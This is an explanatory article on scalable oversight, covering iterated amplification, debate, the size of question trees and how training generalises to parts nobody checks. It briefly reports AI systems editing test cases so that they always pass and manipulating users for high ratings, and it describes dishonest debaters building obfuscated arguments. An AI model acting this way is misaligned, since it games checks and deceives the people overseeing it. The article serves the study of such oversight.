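# Exponentially large question trees: can AI agents generalise to the parts nobody has checked?

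## What is a question tree, and why can nobody check all of it?

A question tree is a question together with everything its answer depends on, arranged in levels that end in items a person can check. The idea comes from research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge. Two methods from 2018, iterated amplification and debate, use such a tree to define the right answer to a hard question. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that model. In debate, two models learn to argue against each other before a judge. In both methods, the tree soon becomes too large for anyone to read, so people judge a small sample and the system has to generalise from it to the rest.

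### The supervision problem

Training an AI system requires some way of telling good output from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. Neither method works for setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs, or take in enough of the facts to judge someone else doing them, and the results take years to arrive. Developers usually turn to a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. For example, user satisfaction may correlate quite well with long-term benefit to society until a system optimises it hard. The system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

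The usual name for this difficulty is scalable oversight, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines as the problem of correctly rewarding behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper and the code behind it. The agent has to make many choices among plausible options. It also has to respect rules that nobody wrote into the task, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper on the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. Li and colleagues do not think the worry is hypothetical, since AI systems in slightly misconfigured coding environments often edit the test cases so that they always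 pass.

Amplification and debate both reduce a question that nobody can judge to questions that somebody can. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes them, along with a related proposal, as ways of using AI capabilities to amplify the signal from human judgement.

### Sub-questions and replies

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider how to decide which of two designs for a public transit system is better. An AI could imitate human opinion, but that opinion may be far from optimal, and training on real outcomes would mean waiting ten years for new data. So a person splits the question into three: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. A split like this, into sub-questions whose answers are enough to answer the original, is called a *decomposition*.

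Usefulness splits again into which needs each design serves well or badly, its capacity and likely usage, and its general performance. General performance splits into how often the system will be out of service, how speeds and waiting times compare, and what the last mile of a journey will cost. On the cost side, one sub-question is how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. The answer depends on interest rates and on how much the people deciding simply prefer to have benefits sooner, which is a value judgement rather than a fact that anyone could look up. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will pick up such judgements along with the skill.

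Each question in a tree is a *node*, a node with nothing below it is a *leaf*, and a line from the top question down to a leaf is a *path*. The transit outline has 17 entries at its third level, even with the branch on risks left unexpanded, and few of them are close to small enough to be leaves. One is to estimate current usage, correct for measurement problems and extrapolate trends, which is a project in itself. Another is to assess how well each design serves particular routes or groups of users on predictability, reliability, routes served and cost. In a city with 200 routes, that entry becomes 1,600 assessments (200 routes × four considerations × two designs).

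Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrive at a different tree by thinking about criticism. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system should point it out. But the alleged flaw may have a flaw of its own, and so on. Their example is where to go on holiday. Alice, one of two AI agents, proposes Alaska. Bob, the other, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Because the judge's opinion may change with every statement, the debate should stop at a statement that the judge can assess correctly and that the other side sees no way to overturn, not merely when the judge feels sure.

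That exchange is one path through the tree, which also contains every other exchange the two agents could have had, including ones about Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, the fact that it is February, or Hawaii. Irving and colleagues treat the entire tree as the reason for the right answer, and the path that strong debaters choose as evidence about the tree.

In a decomposition tree, the branches below a node are sub-questions whose answers are combined to answer the node, while in a debate tree they are possible replies, from which a debater picks one as a chess player picks a move. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants, explained the holiday question both ways in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. As a decomposition, one copy of the traveller looks up flight prices, another looks up climates and a third looks up travel restrictions. As a debate, two models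 propose destinations and attack each other's case. Barnes added that, strictly speaking, a debate has another tree behind it, made up of all the claims that support the top-level answer, and that a debater looking for a mistake is searching that tree for a bad leaf.

The two shapes can differ a lot even for the same question. Suppose the traveller has 1,000 destinations to choose from and can compare any two. A debate needs only two statements, a proposal and a better alternative if one exists, but the tree of possible debates has 999,000 leaves. Decomposition works more like a knockout tournament, with 999 comparisons over ten rounds. Irving and colleagues see the debate tree's shallowness as an advantage, because able debaters can cope with a node with very many branches.

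### How large the trees are

Let every question have three sub-questions, and let the splitting go on for 20 levels. The number of leaves is then

3^20 = 3,486,784,401,

or about 3.5 billion. One person who checked a leaf every minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 29,000 years. Hiring more people does not help for long, since ten further levels multiply the count by 59,049.

A tree with q branches at each node and d levels has q^d leaves, and q can be much larger than three. Li and colleagues discuss a claim in a research paper that depends on the majority verdict of the existing literature, which in their example is 99 published papers. Someone could dispute any of the 99 in turn. Four levels with 99 branches at each node give about 96 million leaves.

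A path through the three-way tree has only 20 steps. Path length grows with the logarithm of the tree's size, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out, and this is the formal reason a debate transcript could stay fairly short even on an extremely hard question. Amplification handles the tree's size differently, by using only one question and the sub-questions directly beneath it in each training step. Both procedures leave almost all of the tree in the *unseen part*, the nodes that never received any human judgement.

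The tree behind amplification has an idealised version called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person, whom the guide names Hannah, receives a question and may pass sub-questions to copies of herself. Each copy may do the same, generally without limit. Time freezes for each Hannah while she waits, so answers seem to her to arrive at once. HCH is meant to give "a good answer" a definite meaning, which Barnes glosses as what a human would answer after more thought and with more resources.

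According to Christiano and colleagues, if training goes well, it produces a single model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human expert. Nobody proposes to assemble the team itself. One suggestion in discussions of the idea is that the team might need about 2^100 members, or 1.3 × 10^30, which is more than 10^20 times the number of people alive. If each person consults two others, the tree needs only 99 levels below the top to reach that size. Training could get there in 99 rounds if each round added one level without any loss, but real training loses something each time.

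HCH might also fail to answer correctly. It works only if hard questions can be broken down into easier ones, all the way to questions Hannah can answer. This conjecture is called the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, and even where it is true, Hannah still has to find the breakdown. A trained model also can't match HCH everywhere. A large enough tree of Hannahs could play perfect chess by assigning every sequence of moves to a Hannah, but according to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, no model trained by amplification can do that. A model can replace the tree only where there is a faster way to reach the same answer.

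### Three senses of "unseen"

Generalisation is performance on cases outside the training data, and a good record in training does not guarantee it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda on how training shapes behaviour, raises the concern that a model could do well on its training objective yet act unsafely in a different setting, for instance because the inputs have shifted or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. In a question tree, "unseen" covers at least three situations, and a system could do well in one and badly in another.

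The mildest case is a new question of a familiar kind, as when a model trained on transit designs for fifty cities is asked about a fifty-first. The *question distribution* is the set of probabilities with which questions come up in training. If test questions come from the same distribution, the share of wrong answers in a random test is a fair estimate of the *average-case error*, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that nobody tested. But the sub-questions in a tree move away from the original subject. A question about buses leads within three steps to interest rates on public debt. Christiano and colleagues therefore require a distribution broad enough to cover every sub-question that arises on the way down, as well as the questions that people care about, and they make the system designer responsible for constructing it.

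Generalising to deeper trees is a separate problem. Suppose that people can check trees of five levels, which have 243 leaves at three branches per node, and that the model has practised on those. No set of five-level examples, however large, will include a question that needs 20 levels. Success on such questions is *depth generalisation*, which a random test on shallow trees can't directly estimate.

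Rare errors also matter because an opponent can search for them. If a model answers all but one in a million leaves correctly in the tree with 3.5 billion leaves, about 3,500 leaves are still wrong. A random check of 10,000 leaves would miss all of them about 99 times in 100, but an opponent searches deliberately and needs to find only one. In a debate, this search is meant to bring the error before the judge. After deployment, an attacker can use the same kind of search to exploit the error. The relevant measure here is *worst-case error*, meaning whether any wrong answer exists that an opponent or an accident could find. Li and colleagues make the corresponding distinction in the theory of debate, between a guarantee that holds on average over a distribution of questions and one that holds for each question separately. An average-case guarantee can hold even with all 3,500 errors present.

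### The hope and the doubt

The hope is that the same ways of splitting questions and combining answers recur throughout these trees, so that a model that learns them from a sample learns something about every node. Christiano and colleagues found some support for this in five toy algorithmic tasks. Supervised learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that supplied the decompositions. That procedure was a hand-written program, not a person, and they expect realistic tasks to need much more. For debate, the corresponding hope is the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, a dishonest line of argument should lose wherever it appears in the tree, even if nobody has inspected that part beforehand. To Irving and colleagues, whether it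 holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Even if the honest side has a winning strategy in theory, training may never find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier work mostly analyses the game between two debaters for a known judge and largely ignores whether a model learns the right function. They also prove that a judge's errors can multiply. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is faultless, but on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d times k. Barnes worried that, even with a careful judge, a dishonest debater may build an argument of so many plausible steps that the honest one knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot say where. She told Filan that her team had not robustly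 shown this by experiment, but that she was pessimistic about it anyway.

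## How is training on a few nodes supposed to cover the rest?

Iterated amplification works through the tree one question at a time, using the model's own answers to the sub-questions instead of exploring the branches below. Christiano and colleagues call the model being trained X. A human expert, H, and several copies of X form an amplified system that can answer harder questions than X can alone. X then learns from that system's answers.

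H has to be able to split a large task into smaller ones and to do very small tasks directly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses network security as an example. H can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and combinations of the two, and can judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The ability to do tasks between these two sizes has to come from training.

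### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run these steps side by side and repeat them throughout training:

1. Draw a question from the question distribution.
2. H asks a sub-question, X answers it, and H reads the answer before asking the next one. After a fixed number of sub-questions, H answers the original question.
3. Train a second model, the *human predictor*, on the records of these sessions. It learns to produce the sub-questions that H would ask and the final answer that H would give.
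4. Draw many more questions and answer them in the same way, with the human predictor in H's place.
5. Train X to give those answers directly, from the question alone.

The usual name for the last step is *distillation*, because it compresses a slow process with several calls to X into a single call.

The human predictor saves H's time. It only has to split questions and combine answers, so Christiano and colleagues expected it to need far less data than a model that learns to solve whole tasks. But H has to keep supplying some sessions until the end of training, because H responds to X's sub-answers, and those change as X does. Early sessions are full of useless sub-answers, which improve later, so a predictor trained only on early sessions would be poor at predicting what H does with good ones.

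Amplification trains X without an answer key. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns in a similar cycle, in which a slow search produces better moves and a fast network learns to imitate them. But the rules of chess determine who won, whereas in amplification a good answer is defined only by how H splits questions and combines the answers. If the human predictor copies H badly, X learns a slightly different task.

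### Sixty-three look-ups in five levels

The task of permutation powering is simple enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ rearranges a set of items, here 64 of them, and σ(x) is the position to which it sends item x. The question is where x ends up after k applications, written σ^k(x), for some k below 64. H can look up a single application and always gets the correct answer. For anything longer, H splits the power in half, with one extra application if it is odd:

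σ^63(x) = σ(σ^31(σ^31(x)))

Each 31 splits into two 15s and a single step, each 15 splits into two 7s and a single step, and so on down to 1. The full tree has five levels below the top question and ends in 63 look-ups.

Amplification avoids writing out the whole tree. To find where x is after 63 applications, H asks X where x is after 31, asks where that item is after another 31, and looks up the last step. X answers each 31-step question in one go, so a deeper tree would not make the session any longer. Across the five tasks in the experiment, each new training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and the human predictor.

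*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares this to the two parts of a recursive algorithm. The base case answers the easiest questions, and the recursive step reduces a question to slightly easier ones. If the model learns both and distillation works at every stage, it can eventually answer a large question in a single call, even though nobody has expanded that question down to its leaves.

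At the start of training, X answers at random. H can handle squares and cubes without help, since these take only two or three look-ups, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then handle powers from 4 to 7 by splitting them into squares and cubes, which X now gets right. The same process then extends to powers from 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. At each stage the amplified system is a little better than X, and X is trained to match it.

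Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each depth and found that X always scored below the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system scored slightly lower than X did one level down, because it needs several correct sub-answers at once. If X gets 99% of the 31-step questions right, and its errors are independent, it will get both halves of a 63-step question right only about 98% of the time. Small losses like this can build up in a deep tree.

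Memory is of little use in this task. There are 64! permutations of 64 items, about 1.3 × 10^89. A training run used at most 200,000 batches of 50 permutations, or ten million in all, so nearly every permutation of that size in a test is new to the model. The rule for splitting a power fits on two lines and is the same for all of them. (Smaller cases are less convincing. Eight items have only 40,320 permutations, and a third of the test examples were of that size, so X could have met many of those permutations in training.)

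### The 2018 experiment

Permutation powering was one of five tasks. In each, X received a set of facts, such as a permutation or a graph, and answered questions about it.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is item x after k applications? | Two halves, plus one look-up if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
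| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | Put 0, then 1, in the first open position and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the part of a graph that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Find the first vertex on the route, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |

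Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers. Both methods began with problems of size 8 and moved up to size 64, increasing the size whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers. Amplification was meant to match supervised learning with less information, and it did so on these tasks, reaching similar accuracy with at worst a modest slowdown in training steps. It needed about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own answers.

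Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, and the loop made roughly a thousandth as many calls to H. This reduces the number of expert labels needed but not the amount of training. Once the problems had grown to full size, each permutation came with 64 questions, so 100,000 batches of 50 permutations would contain 320 million questions. The loop used each question-and-answer pair about ten times, so there would be about 32 million distinct pairs. For every call to H, X would be learning from several thousand answers that the loop produced itself.

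Christiano and colleagues expect this saving to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without that help. Recent work with language models fits that expectation, at least for the mechanics of delegating. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a much larger model breaking up long texts and calling copies of a model on the pieces. The small model's results on four other long-text tasks improved by a median of 28%. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) used 7,705 synthetic samples to teach a model to solve one task in a chain and hand the rest to a fresh copy. Unlike X in 2018, these models had already learned a great deal of language before they were trained on any examples. The number of examples needed to teach delegation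 is also weak evidence of how many it would take to capture a person's judgement on a hard question.

### What a hand-written H leaves out

In 2018, hand-written programs stood in for H and split every question correctly. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

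Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) give some idea of the difficulty in *Iterated Decomposition*. At Ought, a research organisation that studied this kind of reasoning, they tried to get language models to answer questions about scientific papers by breaking them into sub-questions. One task was to describe the placebo used in a clinical trial. The obvious split is to find the most relevant section of the paper and then read off the placebo. When an answer was wrong, a developer looked for the intermediate step that had failed and repaired it, for example by first listing every experiment in the paper and asking about each one separately. After such repairs, accuracy on held-out test papers reached 65% on the placebo task, against 25% for a simpler baseline. It reached 70% against 53% on whether participants kept to a treatment, and 69% against 38% on questions about language-processing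 papers.

So decomposition helped a lot. But the developers found the faulty steps by comparing the results with known correct answers, which Reppert and colleagues always had. Christiano and his co-authors designed amplification for questions that have no such answers. A poor split of the transit question would produce a confident verdict on the two designs, and nobody could check it against the right one. The combining step can also fail. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that language models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered all the sub-questions correctly.

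The trees were also small. Permutation powering ends in at most 63 look-ups and wildcard search in at most 64, so a person could check any of those trees completely in an hour or so. Sequential assignments has 64 variables that each depend on two earlier ones, but because of how Christiano and colleagues generated the definitions, even the last variable needs only about 41 look-ups on average. All of these trees are far smaller than the one with 3.5 billion leaves. The experiment could show that X learns without anyone expanding the tree, but not that this still works when expanding it is impossible.

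Shortest path and union find fit the model of a finite tree less well. To find the first vertex on a route, H asks X for that same vertex, gets a second candidate at random, either from X again or from the neighbouring vertices, and keeps the better one. The sub-question is identical to the question, so the tree never ends. X improves partly through repeated comparison, not only by building up from small questions to large ones. These two tasks needed the most calls to H.

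Training and test problems both ranged in size from 8 to 64, with a third of the examples at each end and the rest spread between them. The model never had to answer a question about 100 items, or about a power above 63. The results are therefore evidence about new questions of a familiar kind, but they don't show whether the model generalises to greater depth.

### The coverage condition

The loop also depends on which questions it draws. X can help with a sub-question only if it has trained on similar ones, so the question distribution has to cover every sub-question down the tree, and each kind must come up often enough for X to learn it.

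Christiano and colleagues chose their distributions to ensure that training covered every level of the tree. For permutation powering, they gave equal probability to five ranges of k: 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. Halving a number in one range always gives a number in the range below, so each level gets a fifth of the training. The more obvious choice, drawing k evenly from 2 to 63, would have put 52% of questions in the top range and only 3% at the squares and cubes that all the higher powers depend on.

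Suppose the distribution left out powers from 8 to 15. H would still ask about those powers whenever a question from the range above came up, and X would have to answer without having trained on them. X might get them right by interpolating from the powers it had learned. If it got one wrong, the mistake would go uncorrected, because the loop trains X on the combined answer as if it were true. The error would then spread to every higher power. In some tasks H can return a question mark when the sub-answers contradict each other, but a wrong position in a permutation wouldn't create a contradiction for H to detect.

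Practice on the easy levels may matter even when every training answer is correct. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, in which a model has to chain permutations given in the question with others that it must learn. They proved that when the training data contains only full-length chains, a broad class of learning methods needs either examples or computation exponential in the length of the chain. With shorter chains mixed in, a polynomial number of examples is enough. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' experiments, in which supervised learning also needed the curriculum to learn the tasks in reasonable time.

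For an open-ended question, nobody can write down the sub-questions in advance, because what H asks next depends on what X has just said. In the transit example, H might ask about borrowing only if X estimates that construction costs will be high. The questions also change as X improves. Christiano and colleagues suggest that H might eventually ask X to propose useful sub-questions. The distribution would then also have to include questions about how to split a question.

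Most of this trouble did not arise in the 2018 tasks. Evans and colleagues point out that each task had its own model, and that each problem broke down into smaller problems of the same kind. A shortest-path question leads to other shortest-path questions. In the transit example, by contrast, one model would have to answer questions about construction, public debt and passengers' habits.

The training distribution also has to balance the different levels of the tree. A tree with three branches per node and 20 levels has about 5.2 billion nodes, and two thirds of them are leaves. If training drew nodes evenly from that tree, the top question would come up about once in 5.2 billion draws. If it drew only top questions, X would get no practice on anything else. X's capacity is limited, so extra practice at one level leaves less for the others. Evans and colleagues list the choice of distribution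 as an open research question.

One option is to train the system on sub-questions it produces itself. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, using language-model agents that can delegate parts of a task to new copies of themselves. The copies can delegate too, so each run produces a tree of tasks, and training uses every node. As the model changes how it splits tasks, the training questions change too. Deep levels usually hold more tasks than shallow ones, so Gandhi and colleagues weight the tasks to give every level the same total influence. In a batch with 10 original tasks and 90 delegated ones, each original task gets a weight of 5 and each delegated one about 0.56, so the weights at each level add up to about 50. The five equal ranges in permutation powering follow the same principle, but here nobody has to know the levels beforehand.

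This keeps the training questions matched to the ones the model currently generates. It does not cover questions that a better decomposition would have produced, and it requires a way to tell whether a delegated task succeeded. In the crafting game that Gandhi and colleagues used for one experiment, a program can verify every intermediate item. For long documents, they had another language model judge success. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) argues that a reward for solved sub-tasks doesn't show whether those were the right sub-tasks to create. An agent could divide a job into ten easy pieces, complete all ten and leave out the part that mattered. In amplification, H is supposed to judge which sub-questions are worth asking, and more sub-questions do not replace that judgement.

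### The answers without the tree

Even if coverage is complete, X does not necessarily learn the tree. X trains on questions paired with final answers, without the sub-questions that H asked in between. Christiano and colleagues say that the decomposition is an artifact of training and that X's own procedure will generally not mirror it. X may instead learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole.

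They regard this as an advantage, because splitting a problem into separate pieces is often inefficient, and a model that had to follow the tree would be inefficient too. Permutation powering has an obvious shortcut. A model can work out where all 64 items go after two applications, then use each table to compute the next, for four, eight, 16 and 32 applications. Combining those tables answers any question about powers below 64 without tracing one item through as many as 63 steps. Wang and colleagues show by construction that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can handle a chain of 64 steps in their related task with only seven layers.

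Such a shortcut does not always exist, as with perfect chess. Evans and colleagues use long multiplication as an example. People can break 384 × 19 into smaller products and those into single-digit ones, but a small network of a simple kind cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even when trained on correct answers. On a problem that is hard to compress, X has to approximate, and Evans and colleagues expect larger errors on inputs outside the training distribution.

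X could therefore reach high test accuracy either with a method that works for every permutation and every power or with one that works only in the range where it trained. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a similar choice in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They compared a model that solves each sub-problem in a separate context, containing only that sub-problem, with a model that reads the entire calculation as one long text. On problems like those in training, the two differed little once they had enough data. On other problems, the model with the long text could fail because it had relied on accidental cues. For instance, if an intermediate value always equalled the final answer in training, the model could learn to copy that value. It was also able to represent the correct rule, but training favoured the simpler one that fitted the data.

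Unlike either model, X reads no written-out calculation, so it cannot copy from one. But the argument about simplicity still applies to X, because nothing in the loop makes it more likely to learn the rule that follows H's decomposition than another rule that fits its training answers.

The alternative is to keep the tree at run time, as Zhang and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues do by having their models delegate to copies of themselves. This leaves intermediate answers that someone could inspect, but the amount of computation rises with the number of nodes visited, so the system cannot reach the bottom of a very large tree. Evans and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system answers directly when X is confident and splits the question when it is not. This works only if X's confidence matches its accuracy. They cite a study of image-recognition networks that found the two matched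 poorly by default, although a simple adjustment corrected much of the mismatch.

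## How can one path of a debate stand for the whole tree?

In amplification, the model trains only on the parts of the tree that the question distribution covers, so errors elsewhere go uncorrected. In debate, an opponent who gains by finding an error chooses which parts to examine.

Under Irving and colleagues' rules, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. To save human time, a model trained on people's verdicts can judge most debates.

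Two further rules keep a debate on one path. An agent can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent has made several. An agent that changes its argument halfway loses, so in the holiday debate, Alice cannot answer a good objection to Alaska by switching to Hawaii.

Suppose Bob has 1,000 possible objections to Alice's answer and raises one. He wants to win, so he picks the one most likely to succeed. If it fails, the other 999 would probably have failed too, whereas the failure of a randomly chosen objection would be little evidence about the rest. The same reasoning applies at every later turn. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about the moves they rejected. In a debate, the inference from one objection to the rest is only as reliable as Bob's ability to pick the best one.

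### Counting primes up to 2^30

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the prime numbers below 2^30. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test all 1,073,741,824.

The correct count is 54,400,028. Suppose Alice claims one more, 54,400,029. The rules require her to say how many of these primes lie in the lower half of the range, below 536,870,912. If she gives the correct figure, 28,192,750, she must claim 26,207,279 for the upper half, which is one too many. She could put the error in the lower half instead, but at least one half must be wrong, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total.

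Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to split that range in two and give a count for each part, and Bob points to the part whose count is wrong. Each round halves the range, so after 30 rounds a single number remains, and Alice's claim about whether it is prime is false. The judge tests that number and Bob wins. The judge's only other work is checking some addition and subtraction. If Alice had given true counts at the start and at every split, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

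Random checking would almost certainly have missed the error. If Alice's false total depends on one misclassified number, a judge who tests 10,000 numbers at random has about one chance in 107,000 of finding it.

The judge has little to do because Bob has to know which half is false at all 30 levels. If he is right 99% of the time at each level, and his mistakes are independent, he reaches the false number in only 74% of debates. To reach it in 99% of debates, he needs to be right about 99.97% of the time at each level. An honest Alice needs similar accuracy, because one wrong count at a midpoint gives Bob a false statement to pursue even if her total is correct.

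Neither agent can learn this by memorising the tree. It contains about 2.1 billion ranges across all levels, and a debate visits 31 of them, so a million training debates would cover at most 1.5%. To do well on the rest, the debaters need a method of counting primes that works on ranges they have never seen. Debate therefore still depends on generalisation, but by the debaters instead of the judge.

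### The PSPACE result

This halving works for many other problems. To check a long simulation, for example, Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues' general result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For any problem in this class, there is a fast judge and a debate of manageable length in which optimal play gives the right answer. As far as anyone knows, a fast judge without debaters can settle far fewer problems.

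The part of the debate that the judge has to read is smaller still. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if a circuit of s logic gates can answer a yes-or-no question, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of a suitable debate. For a circuit of 2^30 gates, that is 33 bits.

These results assume optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds the best move, however much computation that takes. Even counting primes soon becomes too hard as the range grows. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time roughly proportional to the square root of the range. This square root is about 33,000 for numbers up to 2^30, which is easy, but about 10^45 for numbers up to 2^300, which is too much work for any debater.

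Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They hope that agents close to optimal play will still be honest and only miss some arguments, but they admit that this is far from a solid argument. They also say that once both agents are honest, neither gets any practice at exposing lies, so they may forget how, and lying could then start to win again.

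### Fewer levels, more branches

A debater can go wrong at any level of a 30-level path, but some questions allow a much shorter path. To choose among 1,000 holiday destinations, a debate needs two statements, while amplification needs ten rounds of comparisons. Irving wrote in an online discussion of the two methods that a debate can sometimes keep the same depth however many options there are, while the amplification tree gets deeper with the logarithm of their number.

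Amplification and debate differ in who picks the branch. In amplification, H or a model imitating H has to ask the sub-question that exposes a flaw. If the proposal is Alaska and the only better choice is Bali, H has no particular reason to ask about Bali, so H has to work through all the alternatives. In a debate, Bob names Bali, because he has trained to find the strongest alternative.

In the same discussion, Christiano said that an error deep in an amplification tree may never come up during training, whereas a debater with something to gain could steer towards it. He said this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

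Irving and colleagues say amplification could get the same benefit if training rewarded the questioner for revealing inconsistencies instead of teaching it to imitate human questions. Debate cannot flatten every question so easily. To dispute the average of a large data set, the debaters have to work down through smaller and smaller subsets, as they did with the primes. A shallow tree also does not necessarily make Bob's job easier, because he makes one choice among 999 destinations instead of a series of choices between two halves, and has no later round in which to recover from a mistake.

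### Limiting the honest side's work

The PSPACE result would hold even if the honest side could win only by searching through every possible solution. No real model could do that, so we might learn little from the result about real debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols without this weakness. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater can win with roughly T × log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a problem of a million steps, log T is about 20. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

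In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her solution and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier steps it depends on, then decides whether Bob is right. Bob can see the entire argument, so he can redo each step until he finds the mistake instead of guessing his way down a tree. During training, the models predict what a person would say about each step, and people rule only on the disputed steps. After training, the debate runs without people, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object.

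The method can also handle questions people disagree on. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, perhaps 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree that the flaw exists is close enough to 75%.

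This version requires that small errors in such estimates not change the final answer much. That holds for an average over a population, which a few wrong responses hardly affect, but not for whether the number of "yes" responses is odd, where one wrong response reverses the answer. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors measure this sensitivity by a number K, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². The theorem gives only this growth rate, not the actual number of judgements. Even with K = 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step.

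Alice's argument must also be long, because she has to write it out in full, in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up from the same group, explains why writing it all out may be impossible. A model may have learned shortcuts for solving a problem in far fewer steps than any explanation a person could follow. If the length of the readable version grows with the square of the number of steps the model takes, a million steps become a trillion.

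Alice can avoid writing out the whole argument by going back to a tree. She writes out her short version, Bob points to a step, Alice expands only that step, and they repeat this until they reach something a person can check. But Bob again has to know which branch is false before he has seen what is below it.

### When nobody can find the false branch

Prime numbers also provide a case in which Bob can't tell which part of Alice's claim is false. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 2,048-bit number has no factors other than 1 and itself, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't produce the factors, and no one knows a practical way to find them. Alice now splits her claim into two: that there is no such factor below some number X, and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one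 half is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one that both debaters know has a wrong conclusion but in which neither can find the flaw. They don't expect the factoring example to make a debate fail, because Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by what happened in their experiments, in which people debated physics problems.

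The problems involved things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who reasoned carefully but could not work out the answer themselves, so they accepted people who got all five questions right on a reasoning test and at least one wrong on an easy physics quiz. At first the dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, and the researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, debaters had to state separate claims, and an opponent could ask what an earlier statement had meant. The debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, would answer. This made it hard for the debater to change the meaning afterwards.

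These changes dealt with vague lies, but dishonest debaters could still build long arguments out of clear, plausible steps, at least one of which was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics problem they were studying. This evidence is limited because they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for such an argument, the debater starts with the false answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true even though it is wrong. The debater asserts both this claim and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these statements in the same way. In a version they work out in formal logic, exactly one of the two statements is false, and each further round doubles the number of statements but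 still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and the debater who wrote them does not know which one is false. Each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

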